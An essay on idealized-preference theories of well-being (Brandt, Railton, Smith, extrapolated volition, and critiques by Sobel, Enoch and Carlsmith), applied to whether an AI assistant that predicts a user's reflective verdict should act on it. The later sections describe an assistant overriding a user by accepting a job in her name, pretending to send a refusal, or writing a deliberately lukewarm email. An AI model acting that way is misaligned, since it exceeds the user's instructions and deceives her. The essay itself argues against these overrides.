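In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests desires through what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Suppose Nadia wants the job partly because she imagines her father boasting about it. If that desire would fade once she vividly remembered that he never asks about her work, it is irrational in Brandt's sense.

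In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton bases a person's good on the advice an idealized version of them would give. The idealized version of a person A, called A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A and A's circumstances, and perfect skill at choosing means to ends. Railton argues that what is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to end up in A's actual position.

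Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Asking the idealized self for advice matters because its own needs differ from the actual person's. The idealized self already knows everything and has no use for more information, which the actual person may badly need.

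In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argues that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires fit together coherently. Smith also holds that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in the same circumstances. He can count a person's tastes among the circumstances, so people with different tastes can have reason to order different drinks. But if he is right, two people who differ only in their starting values would agree once fully rational, and their quick reactions would not help predict what they would then want.

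The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls his version extrapolated volition. He developed it while asking what a very powerful AI system should aim for, but Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* also applies it to one person. In its simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. You bring lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew what was in the fridge.

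The full process extends a person's present way of deciding by giving them more knowledge, more arguments to consider, a better understanding of themselves, and somewhat more self-control. For example, someone who thinks they want to ban green shoes out of kindness might drop the idea after seeing how much bitterness towards the people who wear them lay behind it.

In this theory, the outcome is fixed for each person at each moment. Arbital compares it to the number of grains of sand on a beach, which nobody knows but which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If you took a pill that made you want to kill people, you would stop wanting what is right, but killing would not become right.

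### Can one mind know every life?

All four accounts rely on a version of the person who knows much more. David Velleman, replying to Brandt in 1988, pointed out that a person has to learn facts in some form, and that the form can affect what the person wants. If Nadia took the job, she and her partner might spend two nights together every weekend, which means spending 261 nights a year apart. She could learn this from a calendar or from a friend's story about crying on a station platform every Sunday.

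Brandt asks for the most vivid presentation, but each of these makes something different vivid. Even if Nadia sees all of them, someone still has to decide how long she spends on each and which comes last, so her desire could depend on who arranged the information even when it is complete.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the appeal to fully informed preferences unworkable. In one of his examples, you would need to know what each of your possible first kisses would be like to compare them all, but once you have experienced one, you can't find out what the others would have been like as a first kiss. Similarly, if Nadia had already lived through ten years of staying, she couldn't then experience the new city as the person who is considering it today.

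If her memory were wiped after each life, she could experience every life without being influenced by the others, but she couldn't compare them until she got the memories back. She would then remember both staying with her partner and leaving, and it's unclear why Nadia should defer to the preferences of such a strange person.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued that what people can appreciate about a life depends on their character. An adviser might need to enjoy solitude to know what is good about living alone in the mountains, but need the opposite temperament to know what is good about a noisy family house. Nobody can have both temperaments at once, and whoever makes the final comparison must have some temperament.

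These arguments mainly count against the idea of *full* information. They make it doubtful that there is a final, fully informed Nadia whose opinion a forecaster could be trying to estimate, but they don't rule out her learning from a weekend in the city or from a friend who took a similar job. Despite his own objections, Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being available.

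### Two orders, two verdicts

Railton saw that his theory needs a reasonably definite answer about what A+ would want. He suggested building up to that answer from small changes. We can be fairly confident that if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such steps might take us to complete information. But this works only if the order of the steps does not affect the final answer, which Railton called "a big 'if'".

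Nadia's decision can show what happens when the order does matter. As before, she will move if she gives her career a weight $w$ of more than 5/9, or about 0.56, and she starts at 0.5. She is going to hear two arguments:

- The career argument is that jobs like this rarely come up twice. It raises $w$ by 0.2, unless $w$ is already below 0.4.
- The relationship argument is that she has underestimated how much she relies on her partner. It lowers $w$ by 0.2, unless $w$ is already above 0.6.

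So each argument works on her unless she is already leaning strongly the other way, in which case she finds it unconvincing.

| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career argument first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Move |
| Relationship argument first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Stay |

In both cases, Nadia starts with the same values and hears the same two arguments. Repeating them would change nothing, because she would again dismiss the one she heard second. She probably wouldn't notice that the order had mattered, because she would remember hearing both sides and finding one weak.

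Order can also favor the argument heard last. Suppose instead that each argument always moves her halfway towards its own extreme, 1 for career and 0 for relationship. If she hears the career argument first, her weight goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then down to 0.375, so she stays. If she hears it second, her weight goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then up to 0.625, so she moves. If she kept hearing the arguments in turn, her weight would end up alternating between about 1/3 and 2/3. Her verdict would then depend on when someone asked her, however long she reflected.

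The numbers are invented, and for many decisions the order may make little difference. A researcher could check by randomly assigning people to hear one argument or the other first. If the two groups reached different verdicts on average, that would show the order matters. If the averages matched, the order might still matter, because some people may adopt the view they hear first and others the one they hear last, and the two effects could cancel out.

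Railton allowed that A+ might find several options equally appealing, and said this would make a person's good "pluralistic" without making it problematic. That covers ties, but Nadia's case isn't a tie, because she clearly prefers to move at 0.7 and to stay at 0.3, and in each case she would think the other verdict was a mistake.

### Why idealize at all?

Even if every order led to the same verdict, we would still need to explain why that verdict should have authority over the person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, illustrates the problem with a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate.

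In the same way, it makes sense to improve the conditions under which Nadia judges what is good for her if there is already a right answer for her to find. But subjectivists think that her desires make things good for her. Enoch argues that they therefore have a natural reason to care about the desires she has, and no obvious reason to prefer the desires she would have under special conditions. Yet a theory based on actual desires implies that a doomed marriage is good for someone who wants it. Subjectivists who use idealized desires instead must explain why, without assuming an independent standard of what is good.

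Enoch considers several explanations for why a theory would appeal to idealized desires. One is that they give more sensible answers. He replies that many theories could be adjusted to give sensible answers, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that people try to imagine their options fully before choosing. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to get right. He concedes that his objection doesn't work against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

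Brandt's theory faces a similar dilemma. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on the theory, distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, any desire that survives the process is rational just because it survives, even a craving so strong that no fact could weaken it. On the second, the process only identifies which desires are rational, so something else must make them rational.

Sobel replies that Enoch has missed the best explanation of why subjectivists idealize. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, because a misinformed desire is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is. The woman in his example wants a happy marriage to her sweetheart, but no such marriage is available. Idealization does aim at facts that already exist, but they are ordinary facts about what each option would be like, so subjectivists can appeal to them without assuming independent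 facts about value.

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers make sure the person is equally hungry for each flavour, has a clean palate, and doesn't taste the flavours in an order that favours one of them. They can design the test without knowing which flavour will win or believing that any flavour is objectively best.

This answer works well for the marriage and for Lonnie's milk, but less well for Nadia. Ice-cream testers vary the tasting order because they regard a lingering taste of toothpaste as contamination. When the career argument makes Nadia less receptive to the relationship argument, it is harder to tell whether it has biased her or taught her something. She could also picture both lives with perfect accuracy and still weigh them differently depending on how she reached her verdict. Both verdicts would then be genuine desires for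 their objects.

Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how many roles it can play. He argues that subjectivism requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Donald Hubin has suggested setting aside hypothetical desires and counting only what people already want for its own sake. If Nadia took the job and was disappointed, this would be a sign that she had never wanted that kind of life for its own sake. A forecast of disappointment would then be evidence about what she wants today, which makes it easier to see why she should care. But Hubin still has to answer a version of Enoch's question, which is why these desires count and her other ones don't.

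### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealizing accounts but has raised three problems for them, the first of which is circularity. Some experiences change people's values by giving them insight and others by something closer to brainwashing, so a theory has to say which ones belong in the ideal process. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no false claims or logical errors. If she reads it, she will think it gave her insight, and if she doesn't, she will be glad she avoided it. She can't decide whether to read it by asking her ideal self, because she would first have to know whether her ideal self has read it.

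Arbital excludes arguments that hack a person's brain, and proposes to identify the valid ones by conditions that we would endorse. Excluding a hypnotic pattern of pixels seems sensible, but the novel shows how hard it is to draw the line. Requiring people to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help, since effective brainwashing would make its victims approve too.

Carlsmith's second problem is indeterminacy. A theory could avoid the circle by using the person's present opinions about how to reflect. But Nadia may want both to decide calmly and to trust her strongest feelings, and which she favours may depend on how well she slept. Her present opinion could also be mistaken. And whatever process she picks, she could imagine a better one. If ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would presumably be better, and there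 is no natural place to stop. More facts can't settle this either, because no fact about the world determines how much weight she should give her career.

The third problem is passivity. Suppose Nadia decides to do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Once she is fully informed, her rule amounts to doing whatever she would do in her current situation, which doesn't help her choose. At some point she has to decide without consulting a better version of herself. Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a person's values, and that even if every process of reflection led to the same verdict, that verdict would be one more fact for the person to respond to. For example, if Nadia learned that every form of reflection would turn her into a ruthless careerist, she could treat that as a warning.

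A defender of idealization might answer that her dislike of ruthless careerism is one of her values, so a good process would have taken it into account. Sometimes that will be right, and the verdict will have come from a bad process. But reflection can also remove the value that a person would have used to object, as the novel does. Someone then has to decide whether the person before or after the change should judge it, and using idealization to decide would assume the answer.

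### More modest versions

One reply is to idealize less. Sobel notes that Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. A theory could go further and correct one identifiable mistake at a time, keeping each correction small enough for the person to understand and approve. In the lemonade example, your friend needs to know only what is in the fridge, not everything, and it's easy to see why they would accept that correction.

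Small corrections avoid most of the problem of comparing every possible life, and make the order less likely to matter. They also answer Enoch's objection reasonably well, since Nadia already wants to be right about the rent and the train times. But they can't settle how much weight she gives her career once she has the facts right, so in cases like hers, partial idealization may leave the choice between the two options open.

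In Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, together with facts such as his tastes and which drinks he can get. The adviser's wish only reflects those facts, so Lonnie needn't defer to an imaginary superior being. Someone can tell him that he is probably dehydrated, and he can drink some water and see whether he feels better. Similarly, Nadia would learn more from hearing *which* facts would change her mind than from hearing that her mind would change.

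The adviser is harder to rely on where no such facts settle the matter. Some critics add that an adviser who knew everything might regard an ordinary, ignorant life as we regard life with severe brain damage, and so might give the person terrible advice.

A third approach counts something as an idealized preference only if every reasonable protocol leads to it. Suppose Nadia would ask the employer about working remotely, whichever argument she heard first. Then she has an idealized preference for asking, but none about whether to move. Reflection can rule some things out even if it has no single endpoint. Carlsmith writes that his possible idealized selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating as many bricks as possible.

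This approach gives up many verdicts, though. Suppose each of ten protocols has a 90% chance of leading Nadia to say yes, and their results are independent. All ten would lead to yes only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). In practice the results would often be related, so they would agree more often, but each additional protocol can only shorten the list of agreed verdicts. Someone also has to decide which protocols are reasonable, and that person could remove a disagreement by leaving out an inconvenient protocol.

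Finally, the person can choose the process, as Nadia did when she specified her own week of reflection. Her choice gives her an ordinary reason to take the result seriously, much as two people who have agreed on an arbitrator have a reason to accept the ruling, but it doesn't prove that the result is what she "really" wants. She might still reasonably conclude that she had chosen the wrong process if the result required her to give up something she couldn't bear to lose.

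How much authority the process should have also depends on how settled her views are. If she has hardly any view about the job, she has little to lose by agreeing in advance to follow the outcome of the week. If she is deeply committed to living with her partner, a process that might end that commitment risks something she cares about now.

A person can also choose a process without agreeing to accept a prediction of its result. Two people who agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling haven't agreed to accept a computer's guess about what the arbitrator would have ruled. If Nadia respects the outcome because she worked through the decision in a way she had chosen, even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't give her that reason.

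### What a forecaster can report

A forecaster doesn't have to settle any of these disputes before making a prediction. "Nadia will say yes on the morning after the week she specified" is true or false whether or not her answer has any authority over her, so even a forecaster who thinks the idea of idealized preferences is confused can make that prediction and score it. But a high score on the one-week forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster has found what Nadia would want with full information, even if idealized preferences have complete authority.

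Nobody can carry out a full-information protocol, so nobody can check a prediction of its result. At best, a forecaster can test predictions for increasingly long and thorough protocols and extrapolate from those. This extrapolation again relies on Railton's big "if" about order. Railton also warned that giving someone the information needed to identify their interests may change those interests, and that even reflecting on a preference tends to affect it. He thought claims about a person's interests needed to allow for this interference.

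When different protocols lead to different verdicts, a forecaster can report at most a distribution of verdicts, each labeled with its protocol. An average can be badly misleading. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that Nadia would decide to move under each of four protocols. The table shows two possible sets of estimates.

| Protocol | If the order matters | If the forecaster knows little |
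|---|---|---|
| Career argument first, alone | 95% | 50% |
| Career argument first, with a friend | 90% | 50% |
| Relationship argument first, with a friend | 10% | 50% |
| Relationship argument first, alone | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, the forecaster has no idea what Nadia would do, and another interview with her might help. In the middle column, the forecaster knows her very well, but more data about her can't move the forecast away from 50%, because the verdict depends on which argument she hears first.

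A forecaster can measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of protocol. If $p_i$ is the chance of moving under protocol $i$, $\bar{p}$ is the average and $n$ is the number of protocols, that share is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

In the middle column it is 0.181/0.25, or about 73%. In the last column it is zero. (The calculation treats the four protocols as equally important and assumes that the estimated chances are accurate.)

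The average also depends on which protocols are on the list. If the forecaster added a fifth protocol nearly the same as the first, with a 95% chance of moving, the average in the middle column would rise from 50% to 59%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about Nadia. The separate estimates are therefore more informative than any single number.

Nadia could make good use of the four estimates, which show that she will probably move if she hears the career argument first and stay if she hears the relationship argument first. She might then distrust whichever argument she heard first, or ask herself why it influenced her so much. That would be further reflection, and all four estimates were predictions of what she would conclude without seeing the table.

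## What to do when the prediction contradicts the stated view

Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant to write an email turning down the job in the other city. The assistant has access to months of her messages, and it predicts that she would accept the job after the week of reflection she designed. She hasn't asked for a prediction. The assistant could do anything from writing the email without comment to accepting the job in her name.

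### From silence to override

The least intrusive response is to write the email and not mention the forecast. This makes sense when little is at stake, when the forecast is barely better than a guess, or when Nadia has already thought hard about the decision. The risk is that she makes a mistake that a single remark would have prevented. The assistant also has to keep the forecast from influencing the email. If it writes a lukewarm refusal in the hope that the employer will make a second offer, it is interfering without telling her.

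It could instead show her the reasons that moved similar people. Perhaps many of those who changed their minds had learned that the employer allowed two days of remote work a week. Nadia can check whether that applies to her. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who think that rational persuasion of this kind respects both a person's liberty and their control over their own decisions. But someone has to select the reasons. If 60 of 100 similar people changed their minds, a list of what convinced them is one-sided unless it also includes why the other 40 did not.

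Showing Nadia the prediction itself gives her new evidence, and she has a strong claim to see it because it is about her. But "you will probably change your mind" contains nothing she can check. She may defer to it, or hold on to her current view to prove it wrong. Telling her how often such forecasts fail would help.

Suggesting a delay is more demanding of her, because she would have to change her plans, but it gives her the week of reflection that the forecast assumes. It is most reasonable when waiting does little harm and the decision is hard to undo. However, a delay can decide the outcome. If the offer expires on Friday, waiting a week means staying. An assistant that recommends waiting only when it disagrees with her also makes one option harder to choose than the other.

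The assistant could also change the default, for example by preparing an email that asks for more time and sending it unless Nadia objects. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein are the best-known defenders of such measures. In their example, a cafeteria director knows that customers take more of whatever she displays prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she may as well choose what is good for them. Thaler and Sunstein say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But a default can work because people don't notice it, and then it gives them no reasons to examine. The cafeteria argument is also weaker here because the assistant, unlike the director, doesn't have to make the choice. Nadia has already told it which email she wants.

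The last option is to override the person's stated view and act on the predicted verdict. Here the assistant would accept the job for her, or pretend to send the refusal.

### Is an override worth it?

A small calculation shows how accurate a forecast has to be. Suppose that forecasts like Nadia's are right 7 times in 12, as in the earlier example of a model that flags people likely to change their minds. Score the outcome of following her present plan as 0. If she really would change her mind, switching to the other option is worth 10. If she wouldn't, switching costs 10. Any override also costs her 3 in lost control, whether or not the forecast is right. If $p$ is the chance that it is right, an override is worth

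$$10p - 10(1-p) - 3 = 20p - 13$$

With $p = 7/12$ this is about −1.3, so leaving her alone is better.

Asking her to reconsider costs her 1 in time and annoyance. If she then reaches her considered answer, she switches only when she really would change her mind, so asking is worth

$$10p - 1$$

which is about +4.8.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Leave her alone | Override | Ask her to reconsider |
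|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| 58% (7 in 12) | 0 | −1.3 | +4.8 |
| 65% | 0 | 0.0 | +5.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| 95% | 0 | +6.0 | +8.5 |

Overriding someone's stated view beats doing nothing only if the prediction is more than 65% likely to be right. On these numbers, asking the person is always better than overriding them, by 2 points even when the prediction is perfect, because asking carries a smaller penalty. So a more accurate predictor doesn't by itself justify overriding people.

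The ranking can change if asking is too burdensome or doesn't work. With a 95% forecast, an override is better than asking if the burden of asking exceeds 3.5. It is also better if only half of the people who would change their minds actually do the thinking, because asking is then worth $0.5 \times 9.5 - 1 = 3.75$, compared with 6 for the override. With the 7-in-12 forecast, doing nothing is always better than an override, and it is also better than asking if fewer than about 17% of those who would change their minds take the suggestion seriously.

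These extensions make the override look slightly better than it is. If the assistant has asked Nadia to reconsider and she has said no, the harm from ignoring her a second time is probably greater than 3. Questions also become more burdensome the more often the assistant asks them. One question about a job offer is helpful, but forty a day about lunch, emails and shoes are not.

The calculation assumes that Nadia's considered answer is better for her than her present one, an assumption philosophers dispute in debates about idealized preferences. If the benefit of following her considered answer were 4 instead of 10, overriding her at a probability of 7 in 12 would be worth −4.8, and asking her would be worth +1.3.

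### Coercion in the name of a truer self

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, explains why a person's loss of control should be weighed even when the forecast is certain. He distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The seemingly harmless wish to be one's own master suggests a division between a "real" self that is rational and far-sighted and an everyday self that follows passing desires. Someone else can then claim to speak for the real self and ignore what the person says.

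Berlin separates two easily confused claims. The first is that somebody else knows what is good for Nadia and may force it on her. He concedes that coercion for a person's own good may sometimes benefit them and even widen their liberty. The second is that she has, in some deeper sense, already chosen it, so nobody is forcing her. He calls this second claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what a hypothetical, different person would choose as her own choice.

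A forecast of Nadia's reflective verdict is a prediction of what she would choose after a week she hasn't yet been through. Even if the forecast is accurate, she hasn't chosen the job, so an assistant that accepts it in her name can't describe this as carrying out her wishes. Berlin makes the related point that sacrificing liberty for justice or happiness may be worthwhile, but it is still a loss of liberty, even if we call it a higher kind of freedom.

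Berlin was mainly worried about states, parties and churches, which can torture people in the name of their real selves. A misdirected email is much less serious. But if a company's assistant treats predicted verdicts as people's true wishes, it does so for all its users at once, and most of them might never find out.

### When paternalism is easiest to defend

John Stuart Mill, whom Berlin treats as a great defender of negative liberty, allowed some interference. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. A passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Gerald Dworkin went further in *Paternalism* (1972), arguing that sensible people would agree in advance to limited interference with decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, as insurance against their own ignorance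 and weakness.

The decision example supports them if the stakes become lopsided. Say that stopping the man is worth 100 if the bridge would have collapsed, and costs 2 if it would have held, because he is only delayed for a minute. With a forecast that is right 7 times in 12 and the usual 3 for lost control, seizing him is worth

$$\tfrac{7}{12} \times 100 - \tfrac{5}{12} \times 2 - 3 \approx 54.5$$

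A forecast too weak to justify overriding Nadia is easily strong enough to justify grabbing him. Shouting a warning would be worth about 57.3 if he could hear it and respond in time, so grabbing him is justified only if there is no time to shout.

The bridge is an easy case because the man is mistaken about a fact, the harm is permanent, the interference is brief, and he can confirm a moment later that he didn't want to drown. Nadia's decision has almost none of these features. She knows the salary and the train times, she could probably move back if she hated the city, and the assistant can simply talk to her. It is still uncertain how much her career matters to her, but interfering with her judgment about that is much harder to defend than correcting a mistake about a bridge.

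Dworkin's insurance argument is a better basis for stronger interventions, because people can agree to them in advance. Nadia could tell the assistant in January to hold any resignation letter for 24 hours, even if she later insists on sending it at once. The assistant would then enforce one of her stated views over another, without having to claim to know her truer self.

### Hidden preferences that may not exist

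When someone's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of them as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks.

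Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students, the sellers, received a mug and said how much they would accept for it. Others, the choosers, said how much they would take instead of a mug. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told "this is yours" seems a poor reason to value a mug more than twice as highly. Even so, the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

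Infante and colleagues return to the cafeteria to test the usual reply, that better reasoning would reveal the true value. Joe is an ordinary customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, along with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still conclude that neither is better overall. If he then takes whichever is at the front, he has made no error of reasoning, so there is no hidden preference for the director to discover. If a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner could invent one, but it would be a stretch to say that Joe had it all along.

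Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably misread it. An assistant can safely point this out.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by arguing that it can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, meaning how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on an ideal process of reasoning. This may answer the psychological objection to purification. It helps less with choosing between two answers that fit the rest of a person's attitudes equally well, such as valuing all mugs at $7 or valuing them all at $3.

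As with idealized preferences, a forecast of what Nadia will say after a specified week can be true however this dispute is resolved. The dispute matters once someone uses the forecast to justify overriding her stated view, claiming that she really wants the job. They then need to explain why today's answer is distorted and should give way to the one she would give after the week.

### When nobody can be asked

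Asking is the better option in most of the comparisons above, but a patient in a coma can't reconsider anything. The choice is then between acting on the prediction and doing whatever the doctors would do otherwise. How much control the patient loses depends on what they said earlier. If they left no instructions, the 3 points for lost control arguably disappear, and following a forecast that is right 7 times in 12 is worth about +1.7. If they left a clear directive, following the forecast would override it, and the value falls to −1.3.

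Equal stakes are unrealistic in medicine, because doctors can usually stop a treatment later but can't revive someone who has died without it. Suppose that withholding treatment is worth 10 if the patient would have refused it and costs 40 if the patient would have wanted it. Withholding is then better only if

$$10p > 40(1-p)$$

so the chance that the patient would refuse has to exceed 80%. Below that, it is better to treat for now and revisit the decision, above all if the patient might recover enough to answer. For a patient who would find continued treatment terrible, the stakes could be the other way round, so someone has to judge them before a prediction is any use.

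The prediction can also contradict the patient's own words. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor whose patient is unconscious but once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The proposed method estimates how much known biases, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, distorted the answers, and then removes the distortion.

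In a simplified case, a treatment has a 50% chance of adding four good years and a 50% chance of taking away three. If the patient's answers imply that losses count double, the treatment is worth $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 \times 3 = -1$, so the patient would refuse. Without the double weight, it is worth $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 3 = +0.5$, and the doctor goes ahead.

The correction has reversed the patient's answer. It is right if the double weight was a quirk of how the survey put the question, but wrong if the patient really did care more about keeping the years they had than about gaining new ones, and the arithmetic can't show which is true. Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer to interview people face to face and let them reconsider their inconsistent answers, which is possible only while the patient can still answer. A family shown a corrected prediction should at least see the uncorrected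 answer beside it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Telling Nadia that she will probably take the job may cause her to take it. Research on recommender systems gives good reason to expect this. *You Know What You Will Like* cites experiments by Cosley and colleagues in 2003 and by Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, which found that people's ratings move towards the predicted rating a site displays. In a later field experiment on MovieLens, Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations changed what members expected of films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched.

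A film rating can drift towards a number shown on a screen, and a half-formed view about a career probably can too. If Nadia adopts whatever the assistant predicts, asking her to reconsider while showing her the forecast would be worth only $20p - 11$, or about +0.7 when $p$ is 7 in 12, because she would be wrong whenever the forecast was. She would be almost as badly off as if the assistant had overridden her, though she would feel that she had decided for herself.

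Because of this effect, a developer who shows people their forecasts and then counts how many came true will also overestimate the model's accuracy. To measure the overestimate, the developer needs a group that never sees the forecasts. For example, the developer could randomly divide 1,500 people whom the model predicts will change their minds into three equal groups, then put everyone through the same reflection protocol. The results in this example are invented.

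| What people see beforehand | Share who reach the predicted verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| A note that many people change their minds about this question | 60% |
| Their own predicted verdict | 75% |

The model's accuracy is 58%, but anyone who looked only at the last group would report 75%. The second group's note encouraged people to think again without telling them where they would end up, and it raised the figure by only 2 points. Most of the 17-point difference therefore came from telling people the answer.

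Such an experiment has to be fairly large. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 17-point difference is about 6 points. With 50 in each group it is about 18, so the developer couldn't rule out that showing the prediction had no effect. If people tend to resist predictions, the same comparison would show the last group scoring below the first.

The hidden group has to be permanent. If a developer trains the next model on the verdicts of people who saw their predictions, that model will learn that people like Nadia take jobs in other cities, when they did so partly because they saw the previous model's prediction. Gârbacea lists value lock-in and manipulation among the risks of personalized models, and proposes managing them by limiting personalization with safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules would stop a model from encouraging violence, but they would probably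 not prevent this problem, because no single suggestion that Nadia take a job is unsafe.

When there is no hidden group, older records can sometimes serve as one, as the forgotten ratings did in the film study. In that study, members still did better than the recommenders on films that had not appeared in their recorded recommendations.

A forecaster can avoid much of the trouble by withholding the forecast until the person has finished reflecting. Nadia could write down her view and her reasons, do her week of reflection, and only then see the forecast. It would come too late to affect her reflection, but a mismatch might still be worth a second look.

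### What AI developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, covers cases like Nadia's. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. But that help may not be acceptable if the person has said they want to improve their own skills.

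Applying this test means predicting what someone would conclude after reflection, usually from a single conversation. But Askell and colleagues limit what Claude may do with that prediction. They want Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude also shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. In Nadia's case, this suggests that Claude should make one honest remark about the job and then write the email she asked for.

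Filling a gap in a request is different from overriding it. Askell and colleagues point out that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a worse example of reading a request too literally, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and it deletes every file. In both cases the user would agree at once that they had meant the sensible reading. Nadia's request to turn down the job has no such gap to fill, so doing something else would override it.

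OpenAI's explanations of its rules put more weight on instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. Users can change many of the defaults. A model may pick up preferences about tone from context, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness only on an explicit instruction. For example, it may infer that Nadia likes short answers, but it should not tell her something comforting and false unless she explicitly asks for that.

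OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes giving critical feedback and not steering them with an agenda. Showing a user reasons fits this much better than quietly changing a default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles from September 2025 for models that act on a user's behalf. These models should stay within a scope the user has agreed to and prefer reversible actions. Accepting a job for a user who had asked the model to decline it would break the first principle and probably the second.

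OpenAI doesn't always defer to the user. In October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off, even if they sincerely want a chatbot to replace their friends. This is mild paternalism, based on a general judgment about what is good for people rather than a prediction about the individual.

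Both companies want their models to serve more than a user's momentary approval, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that approval fades. In the small study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, people's trust in a chatbot's answers often fell within about two days, although trust can fall without anyone regretting what they did. The study suggests an easy check. An assistant that talked Nadia into reconsidering could ask her a month later whether she was glad it had, and its developer could compare her answer with those of people the assistant had left alone.
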